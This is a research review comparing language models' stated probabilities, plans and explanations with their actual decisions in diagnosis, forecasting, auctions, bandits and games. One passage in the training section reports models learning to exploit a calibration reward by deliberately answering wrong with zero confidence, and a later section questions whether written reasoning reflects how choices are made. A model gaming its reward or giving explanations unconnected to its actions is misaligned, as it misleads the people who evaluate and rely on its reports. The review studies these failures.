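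Yamin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each question briefly described a patient, such as a male inpatient aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and asked for the probability of a condition. The four tasks, each with 200 patients, covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each model gave five answers about each patient. In separate conversations, the models also decided whether the patient had the condition, with the option to defer.

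### Naming a rule in the prompt

The ordinary prompt didn't mention a scoring rule. One variant said the score would be based on squared error, and another said absolute error. A third told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from how common the condition is and updating on the evidence. The table shows how far each variant moved the reports from those under the ordinary prompt, in percentage points averaged over the four tasks. For comparison, it also shows how much the answers varied when the model got the ordinary prompt again.

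| Model | Ordinary prompt repeated | Squared error named | Absolute error named | Bayesian reasoning requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

(The figures for repeated prompts are standard deviations; the others are root-mean-square differences.)

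Naming squared error moved the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the question did. Llama was the exception. On the diabetes task, its repeated answers varied by 4.0 points, but naming squared error moved them by 25.2 points.

These figures do not rule out a small effect in the other models. If they compare averages of five answers, as the study's table states, two such averages would typically differ by about 0.63 times the spread of single answers even with no effect. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, that is 5.6 points, and the observed difference is 7.0.

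Even if naming squared error had no effect, this would show little about whether the models respond to the rule. At a credence of 0.7, the best report under squared error is 0.7, which is also what an honest model reports when the prompt mentions no rule. An honest model would therefore give the same answer whether it worked out the best report or ignored the rule.

An improper rule can distinguish a model that optimizes its score from one that ignores the rule. Absolute error is the linear score with its sign reversed, so the first model should move its report from 0.7 to 1, while the second should stay at 0.7. Prompts that name an improper rule seem to be rare, which makes this variant especially useful.

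By this test, the models did not optimize their scores. If a model's reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each to whichever of 0 or 1 was nearer would change them by about 29 points on the measure in the table. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its reports by 6.3 points, so it could have been optimizing only if nearly all of them were already within a few points of 0 or 1. Llama changed its reports by 21.7 points, but it changed them just as much when the prompt named squared error, which gives no reason to change them. It probably reacted to the added text rather than to the formula.

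Yamin and colleagues instead treat the two rules as two tasks about the same patient and count a stable report as a sign of a stable belief. By that standard, a model succeeds if it gives the same report under both rules, although a forecaster who wanted the best score should change the report under absolute error.

The prompt also gave the models a good reason not to change their reports. Yamin and colleagues named the rule and then asked for the model's best probability estimate, and a model that follows this request should report 0.7 under any rule. They did not ask the models which report would score best, so the models may not have noticed that absolute error rewards exaggeration.

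The Bayesian variant shows that the models' reports could change with the prompt. It moved DeepSeek R1's reports by 20.3 points, about twice as far as either scoring rule did, and their typical distance from the true probabilities rose from 21.9 to 27.3 points.

### Comparing reports with decisions

A model gains nothing from a score named in a prompt, and Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to justify assuming that a model prefers any particular score. Their main tests therefore check whether any set of preferences could make the model's decisions consistent with its reported probabilities.

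The sufficiency test checks whether the report contains all the information about the outcome that the model used in its decision. Suppose a model reports 0.6 for 100 patients, of whom 60 are sick. If it bases its decisions only on that 0.6, it should diagnose the same share of the sick patients as of the healthy ones. But suppose it rates 50 patients at 0.8 and the other 50 at 0.4 when deciding, and diagnoses only those at 0.8. If these ratings are accurate, it diagnoses 40 of the 60 sick patients (67%) and 10 of the 40 healthy ones (25%). The model then used information in its decisions that it left out of its reports.

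With a for the decision, y for the outcome and r for the report, the condition is

P(a | r, y) = P(a | r).

Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds for anyone who acts on the reported probability, whatever their goals and attitude to risk, as long as any randomness in their choices is unrelated to the patient.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. Yamin and colleagues measured the information that decisions and outcomes share beyond the report, and it was reliably above zero every time. To judge the size of the failures, they trained a program to predict each decision from the report, and then gave it the outcome as well. The table shows how much knowing the outcome reduced the program's logarithmic loss:

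| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Crying infants | 11.5% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fever | 4.7% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.2% | 2.8% | −2.4% | 12.3% |

For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the reduction was below 5% on three of the four tasks, so its reports contained most of the relevant information.

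Knowing the outcome did not reliably improve the predictions in four of the 16 combinations, which fits poorly with a failure in every case. The combination of Llama and crying infants had the most shared information, yet knowing the outcome improved the predictions by only 0.6%. This may be because each patient appears five times, with the same outcome and often the same decision, so a chance match between outcome and decision can look systematic. The prediction method avoids this problem because it never trains and tests on the same patient.

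Yamin and colleagues also gave the program the facts from each patient's description, in case a model has different priorities for, say, older patients. The outcome still improved the predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations, which they interpret as remaining inconsistency. But the models received no other information about the patients, so once the program fully accounts for those facts, the outcome cannot help predict any model's decisions, consistent or not. The remaining improvement more likely means that the program could not learn everything relevant from 200 patients.

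A model can also fail the sufficiency test without withholding anything. Since its reports vary from one conversation to the next, it can give two patients the same report even though it usually rates one higher. The decisions and the outcomes will both tend to follow the usual rating, so noise in the reports could explain small failures.

The monotonicity test checks whether choices shift steadily with the report. Let u₁ be the advantage of diagnosing the condition, compared with ruling it out, when the patient is sick, and u₀ the advantage when the patient is healthy. At a report of r, the expected advantage is

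r·u₁ + (1 − r)·u₀,

which is a straight line in r. If diagnosing is better for sick patients than for healthy ones, the share of patients diagnosed should never fall as the report rises. The same applies to choices that involve deferring, if the option to defer does not affect the relative odds of the other two choices.

Only Llama on the diabetes task showed statistically significant reversals between diagnosing and ruling out. When comparisons with deferring are included, eight of the 16 combinations of model and task had no significant reversals. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none on any task.

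Passing both tests would show only that the reports are as useful for predicting decisions as real credences would be, not that they are honest. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a model that reports and decides at random passes the sufficiency test. So does a model that always distorts its credence in the same way. If it reports 0.6 whenever its credence is 0.7, and 0.7 whenever its credence is 0.9, its reports still distinguish the same patients and rank them in the same order. The Pittsburgh students who moved their reports toward one half could also pass both tests if they did so consistently.

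Yamin and colleagues also check whether a model's reported probabilities are consistent with each other, regardless of its decisions. Suppose a model considers a patient equally likely to be under or over 50, and gives a probability of disease of 0.2 for the younger group and 0.6 for the older one. When the age is unknown, it should report the average, 0.4. The models typically deviated from such averages by much more than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. Models whose reports fit their decisions well were not consistently closer to these averages.

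### Reading a probability off a series of decisions

An experimenter can detect a consistent distortion by setting the payoffs. Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases and stated the penalty for each kind of error, so each decision had a known cutoff, the probability above which predicting the event was the better choice. If a model predicts the event at cutoffs up to 0.6 and its absence from 0.7 upward, its decisions imply a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Sun and colleagues compare this range with the probability the model reported under the quadratic rule in separate conversations. The quadratic loss weights such decisions equally across all cutoffs, so a forecaster with a single credence should report a probability within that range.

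The comparison works only for coherent series, with at most one switch, in the right direction. Their share depended on the model and on how many features each case had:

| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
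| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Only 10 of the 512 possible patterns of nine decisions are consistent, so a model that decided at random would produce a consistent pattern about 2% of the time. Even Qwen's rate of 44.5% is far higher. But more than half of Qwen's series on the hardest tables do not imply any single probability, so the comparison leaves out the cases where its decisions were least coherent.

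Sun and colleagues graph the distance between reported and implied probabilities but do not report an average. The two were closest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and further apart for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. They were also further apart for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, even on easy tables. Because the cutoffs are 0.1 apart, this method can miss a distortion of a few percentage points.

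Expected losses give some idea of how much the mismatch matters. With five features, the expected loss from Gemini 3.5 Flash's decisions was 1.6% of the largest possible loss, but it would have been 2.6% if the decisions had followed the model's reported probabilities. The model therefore seems to have based its decisions on better estimates than it reported, which is the kind of discrepancy the sufficiency test is meant to detect. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning showed a small difference in the other direction, with a loss of 2.1% from its own decisions and 1.7% if it had followed its reports.

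Every report in this comparison came from a prompt that stated the quadratic rule and recommended honesty, so the comparison cannot show what difference the rule made. Still, if the rule had led the models to report probabilities other than the ones they believed, their reports should have differed more from their decisions. With reasoning, the strongest models' reports stayed close to their decisions.

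### Training on a scoring rule

A rule named in a prompt can improve a model's score only if the model works out what the rule rewards and acts on it. Training on a rule doesn't require either step, and the model may never see the rule. The model makes several forecasts, a program scores them, and an update to the model makes the better-scoring forecasts more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained models on five rules with a prompt that named none of them and asked for a well-calibrated forecast.

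The researchers trained five copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, one copy for each scoring rule. They knew the outcomes, but the models saw only earlier news. Each model made eight forecasts per question, and each forecast earned a reward equal to its score minus the average score of the eight.

All five rules are strictly proper, so they have the same best report. Three of them are the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules. The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), give the most weight to cutoffs around 0.125 and 0.5 respectively.

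These are the results on 965 new questions:

| Training rule | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Quadratic | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
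| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

(Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. Ranking accuracy is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.)

Training on any of the rules lowered the quadratic loss, and the differences between the trained models were mostly small. The models differed more in calibration. The one trained on the logarithmic rule had a calibration error of about 4 percentage points, while the one trained on Beta(8,8) had an error of almost 10 points, not much better than the untrained model.

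Rules with the same best report can still rank two imperfect reports differently. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.22, and the model's forecasts include 0.1 and 0.3. A forecast of 0.3 leads to the wrong choice at cutoffs between 0.22 and 0.3, and a forecast of 0.1 does so at cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.22. The quadratic rule weights all cutoffs equally, so 0.3, which is closer to 0.22, has the better expected score. Beta(8,8) puts much more weight on cutoffs near 0.3 than on those near 0.1, so 0.1 has the better expected score. If training ends before the model's forecasts are perfect, these differences in ranking can affect what it has learned.

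Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, more information about the outcomes, and less random variation. The models trained on the quadratic and logarithmic rules had nearly equal scores but had improved in different ways. The quadratic model gained the most from information, and the logarithmic model had the least random variation.

Most of the models were trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In repeat runs with three random seeds each for the logarithmic and quadratic rules, the small differences in overall scores depended on the seed, but the contrast between information and random variation remained. The models also wrote different amounts before forecasting, from an average of about 360 tokens (short pieces of text) with the spherical rule to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8). The amount of reasoning could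 explain part of the differences.

The training procedure can undo a scoring rule's incentives. GRPO, a common training method, divides the rewards for each question by their spread, but Turtel and colleagues leave out this step to preserve the incentive for honesty. In a group of two forecasts, 0.1 and 0.3, the quadratic rule scores the 0.3 forecast 0.32 higher if the event happens and 0.08 lower if it does not, so 0.3 is better on average when the event's probability is above 0.2. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal, so 0.1 gets the higher average reward whenever the probability is below one half. Training then pushes forecasts toward the extremes, much as the linear score would, even though the quadratic rule is strictly proper.

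Another problem arises when a model can influence the event it is forecasting, such as whether its own answer is correct. If training uses only the quadratic rule, a model with an even chance of answering correctly has a loss of 0.25 when it answers and honestly states a confidence of 0.5, but a loss of 0 when it deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that models trained on rewards with this flaw can learn to exploit it on some questions.

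Adding one point for a correct answer removes the flaw. An honest model with probability p of being correct then earns p² points on average, so a better chance of being correct always raises its expected reward.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that have the same best report but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One of them gives c points for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At a credence of 0.5, stating 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032. Compared with models trained on the other rewards, models trained on such rewards tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. This supports Turtel and colleagues' conclusion that the choice among proper rules matters in training.

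Researchers can also train a model on decisions instead of reports. For a forecaster with a single credence, the two goals nearly coincide, but Sun and colleagues' hail-warning experiment showed that Qwen3-8B could learn to make much better decisions without learning to report the probabilities that would justify them. Training on decisions alone reduced the model's total decision loss by 18.4 percentage points, but reduced the loss due to inaccurate reported probabilities by only 2.0 points. When half the training examples rewarded accurate probabilities and half rewarded good decisions, the reductions were 15.9 and 13.6 points.

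## Explanations and choices scored separately

When a model writes an explanation before it acts, an experimenter can score the explanation and the action separately and see which is wrong. The studies that do this use auctions, games and questions about concepts instead of scoring rules, so they can't show how often models misreport probabilities. They do show how a model's choice can fail to match its explanation.

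People often confuse three findings from such studies. Suppose a model faces the lopsided rule described earlier, with an urn for which the best report is 0.875. If it works out 0.875 but reports 0.7, its explanation is right and its choice is wrong, which is a comprehension–behavior gap. If it explains that honesty always scores best and reports 0.7, its explanation is wrong and its choice follows from that explanation, which is an ordinary misunderstanding. If a hint in the prompt raises its report from 0.7 to 0.875 but its explanation stays as bad as before, only its choice has improved. Teaching the rule could correct a misunderstanding, but it would not help a model that can already work out the best report.

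### An auction that works like a scoring rule

The most detailed evidence comes from *Engineering Simplicity*, by Kehang Zhu, Anand Shah and David Parkes, which uses second-price auctions. All bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the prize is worth $30 to a bidder. The table shows what the bidder gains from three possible bids:

| Highest rival bid | Bid $25 | Bid $30 | Bid $35 |
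|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $27 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $33 | $0 | $0 | −$3 |

Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $27, a bid of $25 misses the chance to buy the item for less than it is worth. If the highest rival bid is $33, a bid of $35 wins the item at a loss. Bidding $30 is never worse than either, whatever the rivals do, because a bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, not the price they pay.

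This auction is closely related to the quadratic rule. Suppose the prize is a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the only rival bid is a random number between 0 and 1. A bidder with credence p who bids r gets the ticket whenever the rival bid t is below r, so the expected profit is the integral of p − t from 0 to r:

pr − r²/2 = p²/2 − (r − p)²/2.

The last term is half the loss that the quadratic rule adds for reporting r instead of p. At a credence of 0.7, bidding 0.7 earns 24.5 cents on average and bidding 0.6 earns 24 cents.

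Bidders also lose little from small errors in an ordinary second-price auction, for the same reason as under a scoring rule. A bidder who values the prize at $30 but bids $25 loses out only when the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30. Against two rivals who bid their true values, each drawn at random from $0 to $49, bidding $25 instead of $30 lowers the average gain from about $3.80 to about $3.50.

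The auction also shares a weakness with proper scoring rules, because a model can bid perfectly by copying its value from the prompt.

### Better bids without better explanations

In each of Zhu and colleagues' auctions, a model bid against two others. Its prompt included its value, a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, and an instruction to write a plan of at most 50 words before bidding. The four main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They date from 2024 and early 2025, although the paper appeared in September 2026. Zhu and colleagues chose models that could follow the task but still made enough errors for a change in the prompt to matter.

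With the ordinary rules, the bids missed the value by $3.20 on average. All four models tended to bid too low, whereas people in such experiments usually bid too high. Zhu and colleagues then added a note to the prompt explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays. The average error fell to $1.95, and all four models improved. Yet none of the 600 plans the models wrote after reading the note repeated its point, and the share of plans that correctly stated the payment rule went from 3.9% to 2.8%.

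Another prompt, which asked models to consider the worst outcome of each possible bid, had the opposite effect. The share of plans that mentioned the worst case rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error fell only from $3.24 to $3.07, because Claude and Gemma improved while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse. Models given this prompt bid no better when they wrote about the worst case than when they did not.

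The table compares these prompts with four others:

| Addition to the prompt | Plans with the targeted language | Average bid error |
|---|---|---|
| Your bid does not set the price | 0% → 0% | $3.20 → $1.95 |
| What happens if you win or lose | 33.0% → 32.7% | $3.20 → $1.29 |
| Consider the worst case | 2.0% → 43.0% | $3.24 → $3.07 |
| Consider what rivals will bid | 27.8% → 42.7% | $3.16 → $3.93 |
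| Consider what rivals expect of you | 27.8% → 51.3% | $3.16 → $3.87 |
| Be averse to risk | 29.0% → 99.3% | $3.20 → $4.71 |

Zhu and colleagues tried 20 such changes, and none clearly improved both the language and the bids. Some of the increases in language are just repetition, since a model that reads about risk will probably write about risk.

The improvements in the first two rows are less certain than they look. Zhu and colleagues had singled out these comparisons as primary, and on that basis both are statistically significant (p = 0.015 and 0.017). After correction for all 20 comparisons, both have a q-value of 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither is significant in a stricter test that treats each model as a single observation, but that test has only four observations and can detect very little. About 40% of the plans were exact duplicates, because a model often wrote the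 same plan when it had the same value. The main results held when Zhu and colleagues removed the duplicates.

The measure of language is also crude, because a program searched the plans for set phrases and could miss the same idea in other words. As a check, Zhu and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a sample of the plans and look for any reason why bidding one's value is safe. It found one in only 2.7% of the main models' plans, so the idea was rare even when other wordings counted.

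Even so, the models may have understood the note. A 50-word plan leaves little room for theory, and a model had no obvious reason to repeat something it had just read. But the better bids don't prove that the models understood it. The note also included advice to think of the bid as a maximum price, which nearly states the answer, and a model could follow that advice without knowing why it is good. Finding out whether the models understood would take a separate comprehension test, such as asking which bid is best and why.

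The students who learned the key fact about a matching procedure showed the reverse pattern. Their understanding improved more than their behavior did. But they took a test of understanding, while Zhu and colleagues could score only what the models happened to write.

### Bad plans, faithfully carried out

The plans rarely explained the auction well, but they predicted the bids closely. The models named a dollar amount in 80% to 93% of their plans, and the actual bid differed from it by $0.28 to $0.82 on average, depending on the model. Three of the four models followed their plans to bid below, at or above their value in at least 97% of cases, and Gemma did so in 83%.

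Many of the errors were therefore already in the plan. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to leave some profit. For example, GPT-4o planned this with a value of $34 and bid $33.90. The plan would make sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid and gain nothing if they bid their full value. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding below the value doesn't reduce the price and can only lose an auction that would have been profitable to win.

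Bidding ten cents below the value does little harm. The largest errors came from plans with no reason for bidding near the value, and those bids were $4.84 too low on average. In one such plan, Gemini had a value of $17, decided that half of it was a good starting point, and bid $8.50.

GPT-4o's plans hardly depended on the auction's rules. It planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and in theory bidders should bid above their value. GPT-4o's bids averaged between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules. A forecaster who gave the same report under every scoring rule would make the same kind of error.

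These results suggest misunderstanding more than a gap between comprehension and behavior. The models wrote plans suited to a different auction and then followed them, much like the sellers whom Cason and Plott suspected of mistaking one game for another.

Zhu and colleagues also tested four stronger models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the ordinary rules, their bids missed the value by $0.03 on average, so the helpful notes could not improve them. Their explanations were also better, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 45% of their plans contained a reason why truthful bidding is safe.

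One change of wording still made two of the models bid less accurately. It described the highest rival bid as a "price to win" that the winner would pay, which is accurate for a second-price auction. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding exactly its value, but with this wording its bids were off by $8.70 on average. The average error of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

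In 145 plans, most of them written with this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 formally derived the best strategy for a first-price auction, although it was bidding in a different kind of auction. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, that strategy is to bid two thirds of one's value, or $20 for a prize worth $30. The derivation was correct for a first-price auction, and the bids followed it. GPT-4o also confused the auctions when it bid $33.90 with a value of $34, but it lost far less because it bid only ten cents below its value.

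### Correct calculations and familiar buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a clear case of models giving right explanations but making wrong choices. In their task, a bandit problem, a model has 50 presses to share among several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around an average that the model doesn't know. To get the most reward, the model has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as return to good ones.

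A standard algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB, balances the two. It gives each button the value

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button, and then presses the button with the highest value. A button that nobody has pressed has n = 0 and an infinite value, so the algorithm tries every button once before repeating any.

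Schmied and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, to write down the algorithm, calculate the values and choose accordingly. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. A choice was greedy if the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried when another button had a higher value. The table shows how often each combination occurred, as a share of all presses:

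| | Greedy choice | Choice the algorithm recommends | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper gives two figures for greedy choices after a correct calculation, 58% and 64%, and the table reconciles them. Such choices made up 58.1% of all presses. The top row adds up to 90.3%, so they made up 58.1/90.3, or 64%, of the presses with a correct calculation. The 64% is therefore the right figure for how often Gemma chose greedily after calculating correctly. It made the recommended choice after only 24% of its correct calculations. (The main text puts the share of correct calculations at 87% and the appendix at 89%, both slightly below the table's total.)

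All the greedy errors involve untried buttons. Once a model has pressed every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as following the algorithm. Gemma's main failure was therefore pressing buttons it had already tried while others still had infinite values. Schmied and colleagues told it explicitly that infinite values are better and that it should prefer them, but the results were similar.

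The published example also makes it less clear that Gemma knew what to do. Gemma had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times. It calculated values of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and gave the untried buttons infinite values. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. Both finite values were wrong, but the untried buttons still had the highest values in the calculation, which is all the test requires.

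In this example, the mistake is in the explanation's written conclusion, and the wrong choice follows from it. The explanation counts as right if only its calculated values are scored, but wrong if its conclusion is scored. If the other cases resemble this one, much of the apparent gap between explanation and choice is a gap between the calculated values and the conclusion within the explanation.

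Greedy choices also don't always reduce the total reward. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, an algorithm that tries every button once has little time to benefit from what it has learned, and Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters did better than UCB. The greedy choices still show that Gemma did not follow the procedure it was told to use.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, to train smaller versions of Gemma 2. The 2-billion-parameter version lost less reward than before, and the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training raised the share from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the model's average result improved from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Results for the 9-billion-parameter version were mixed, and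 in one comparison it did better without the training.

The paper concludes that training narrows the gap between knowing the best report and giving it. But it measures that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller models struggled with the calculations, and reports the effects of training only for the smaller models. Training clearly improved their choices, but it is still unknown whether it made those choices fit the calculations better.

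### Stating a random strategy and playing it

In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to reason about the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors and then choose one option. The only strategy an opponent can't exploit is to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance. All 20 models stated this correctly, but most strongly favored some options across 100 separate games.

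To measure the imbalance, Guo and colleagues add up the differences between each option's share and one third, and halve the total. Perfectly even play gives 0, and always making the same choice gives 0.667. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max scored 0.667, OpenAI's o3-mini 0.647 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.637. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to even play, with 0.107. A genuinely random player would score about 0.06 on average over 100 games, so GPT-4 Turbo was not far off. (The text also names xAI's Grok-3 as one of the most extreme models, but its score in the table is only 0.213.)

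The models still had favorites when random strings of letters replaced the names "rock", "paper" and "scissors", so the preferences did not come only from those words. The order of the options also mattered. GPT-4.5 tended to choose whichever option beats the one listed first, while eleven models favored rock regardless of order.

No single choice was a mistake, although this looks like a gap between what models know and what they do. Each game was separate, and no opponent was learning the model's habits. Against an opponent who plays at random, rock, paper and scissors all have the same expected result. A player with a habit loses more games only if the opponent exploits it. If a player chooses rock 67% of the time and splits the rest equally between paper and scissors, an opponent who always plays paper wins 67% of the games and loses only 16.5%.

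Stating the right mix also requires a different ability from producing it. People, too, are bad at producing random sequences, and researchers have replicated this finding for more than a century, according to *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024). Someone who knows the right strategy can roll a die instead, but Guo and colleagues' models had no similar aid.

A fairer test supplies the randomness for the model. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, did this with a game in which two players race seven horses of different speeds, one pair at a time. Picking the horses at random is a safe strategy in this game. In every round, the program suggested a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore. When told that random play was the equilibrium, the stronger models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, followed the suggestions more often, while the weaker ones mostly kept to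 their own strategies.

Yang's results for the weaker models are better evidence of a gap between knowing and doing than Guo and colleagues' results, because Yang's models had the correct strategy and a way to carry it out. But they had only been told the strategy and had not shown that they understood it. Yang's study was small, with ten tournaments for each pair of models. It also found that the strong models stopped randomizing against weak opponents, which is sensible if those opponents are predictable.

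In repeated rock-paper-scissors, playing each option a third of the time can be the wrong goal. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) analyzes games against 15 programs with fixed strategies, which a player can beat by finding the pattern. The best recent language models kept more sophisticated models of their opponents than people did. A language model that strongly favors one option may be exploiting its opponent's weakness.

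Some of the difficulty with randomness comes from training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant makes it less random and easier to exploit in such games. Prompting can help. In the method from *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model writes a random string and then derives its choice from it, which allowed a model to defend itself against strong rock-paper-scissors programs. Models that fail to randomize may know what they should do but lack a technique for doing it.

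A forecaster never has to randomize under a strictly proper scoring rule, so Guo and colleagues' results are less relevant to scoring rules than the auctions are.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A model can also appear to understand a concept by defining it correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but fills a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. It then recognizes that the word doesn't rhyme.

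The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then misapplied a concept that they had defined correctly:

| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

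The models got about 27% of the judgments wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 0.55 because they double the error rate, so that random guessing, which gets half of these questions right, scores 1. The other two rates are not doubled, so 0.55 and 0.40 are not directly comparable.

They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways, so a small set of well-chosen questions can rule out every human misunderstanding. A model that answers all those questions correctly and still misinterprets the concept must be misunderstanding it in a way people do not.

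The argument depends on a correct definition proving that a person understands a concept, which is doubtful for many concepts. In the matching experiment described earlier, many participants could calculate a procedure's outcome but did not know which ranking was best for them. A definition can also be easy to memorize, but using it takes a separate skill, so someone who knows exactly what a haiku is can still miscount the syllables.

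Some of the errors may not be errors of understanding. For the psychological concepts, the models judged posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioral scientists supplied the correct answers. Whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy, for instance, can be a matter of opinion. The formal definition is also very strict, since even one misapplied example means that the model's interpretation differs from the correct one. An otherwise excellent student who made one mistake would not count as understanding the concept.

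The rates are still too high to dismiss as occasional slips, at least for these models, all from early 2025 or earlier. They are a good reason to test a model's understanding of scoring rules with a problem like the lopsided rule rather than by asking it to define "strictly proper".

### Does the written reasoning produce the choice?

A close match between a plan and a bid doesn't prove that the plan produced the bid. A model might settle on a bid by some other process and then write a plan that fits it. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues as evidence that written explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

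Results from another version of the auction offer some evidence that good choices can come from something other than the reasons a model writes down. In this version, the price rose step by step, and the model only had to decide whether to stay or leave. All four main models bid closer to their values, and many of their plans stated the right rule, which is to stay until the price reaches one's value. Claude 3.5 Haiku's exits missed its value by $0.27 on average when it stated the rule and by $0.43 when it didn't. Both errors are small, so the new format seems to have helped even when the model didn't state the rule.

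Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement from the note about prices could have come through the signs of understanding they measured in the plans. Their best estimate is close to zero, with an upper limit of 35%. The calculation relies on strong assumptions and covers only understanding that the models expressed in words the researchers' program could detect. Understanding that never appeared in a plan could account for the rest of the improvement.

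Written reasoning does affect choices in other experiments. When Schmied and colleagues told models of three sizes not to reason before pressing a button, models of every size tried only about 25% of the ten buttons. With reasoning, the smallest tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. Wu and colleagues found that models chose better when a separate prompt led them to calculate an expected value. These comparisons show that writing something first changes the choice, but not that the model chose for the reasons it gave. The extra text could help just by putting the relevant numbers in one place.

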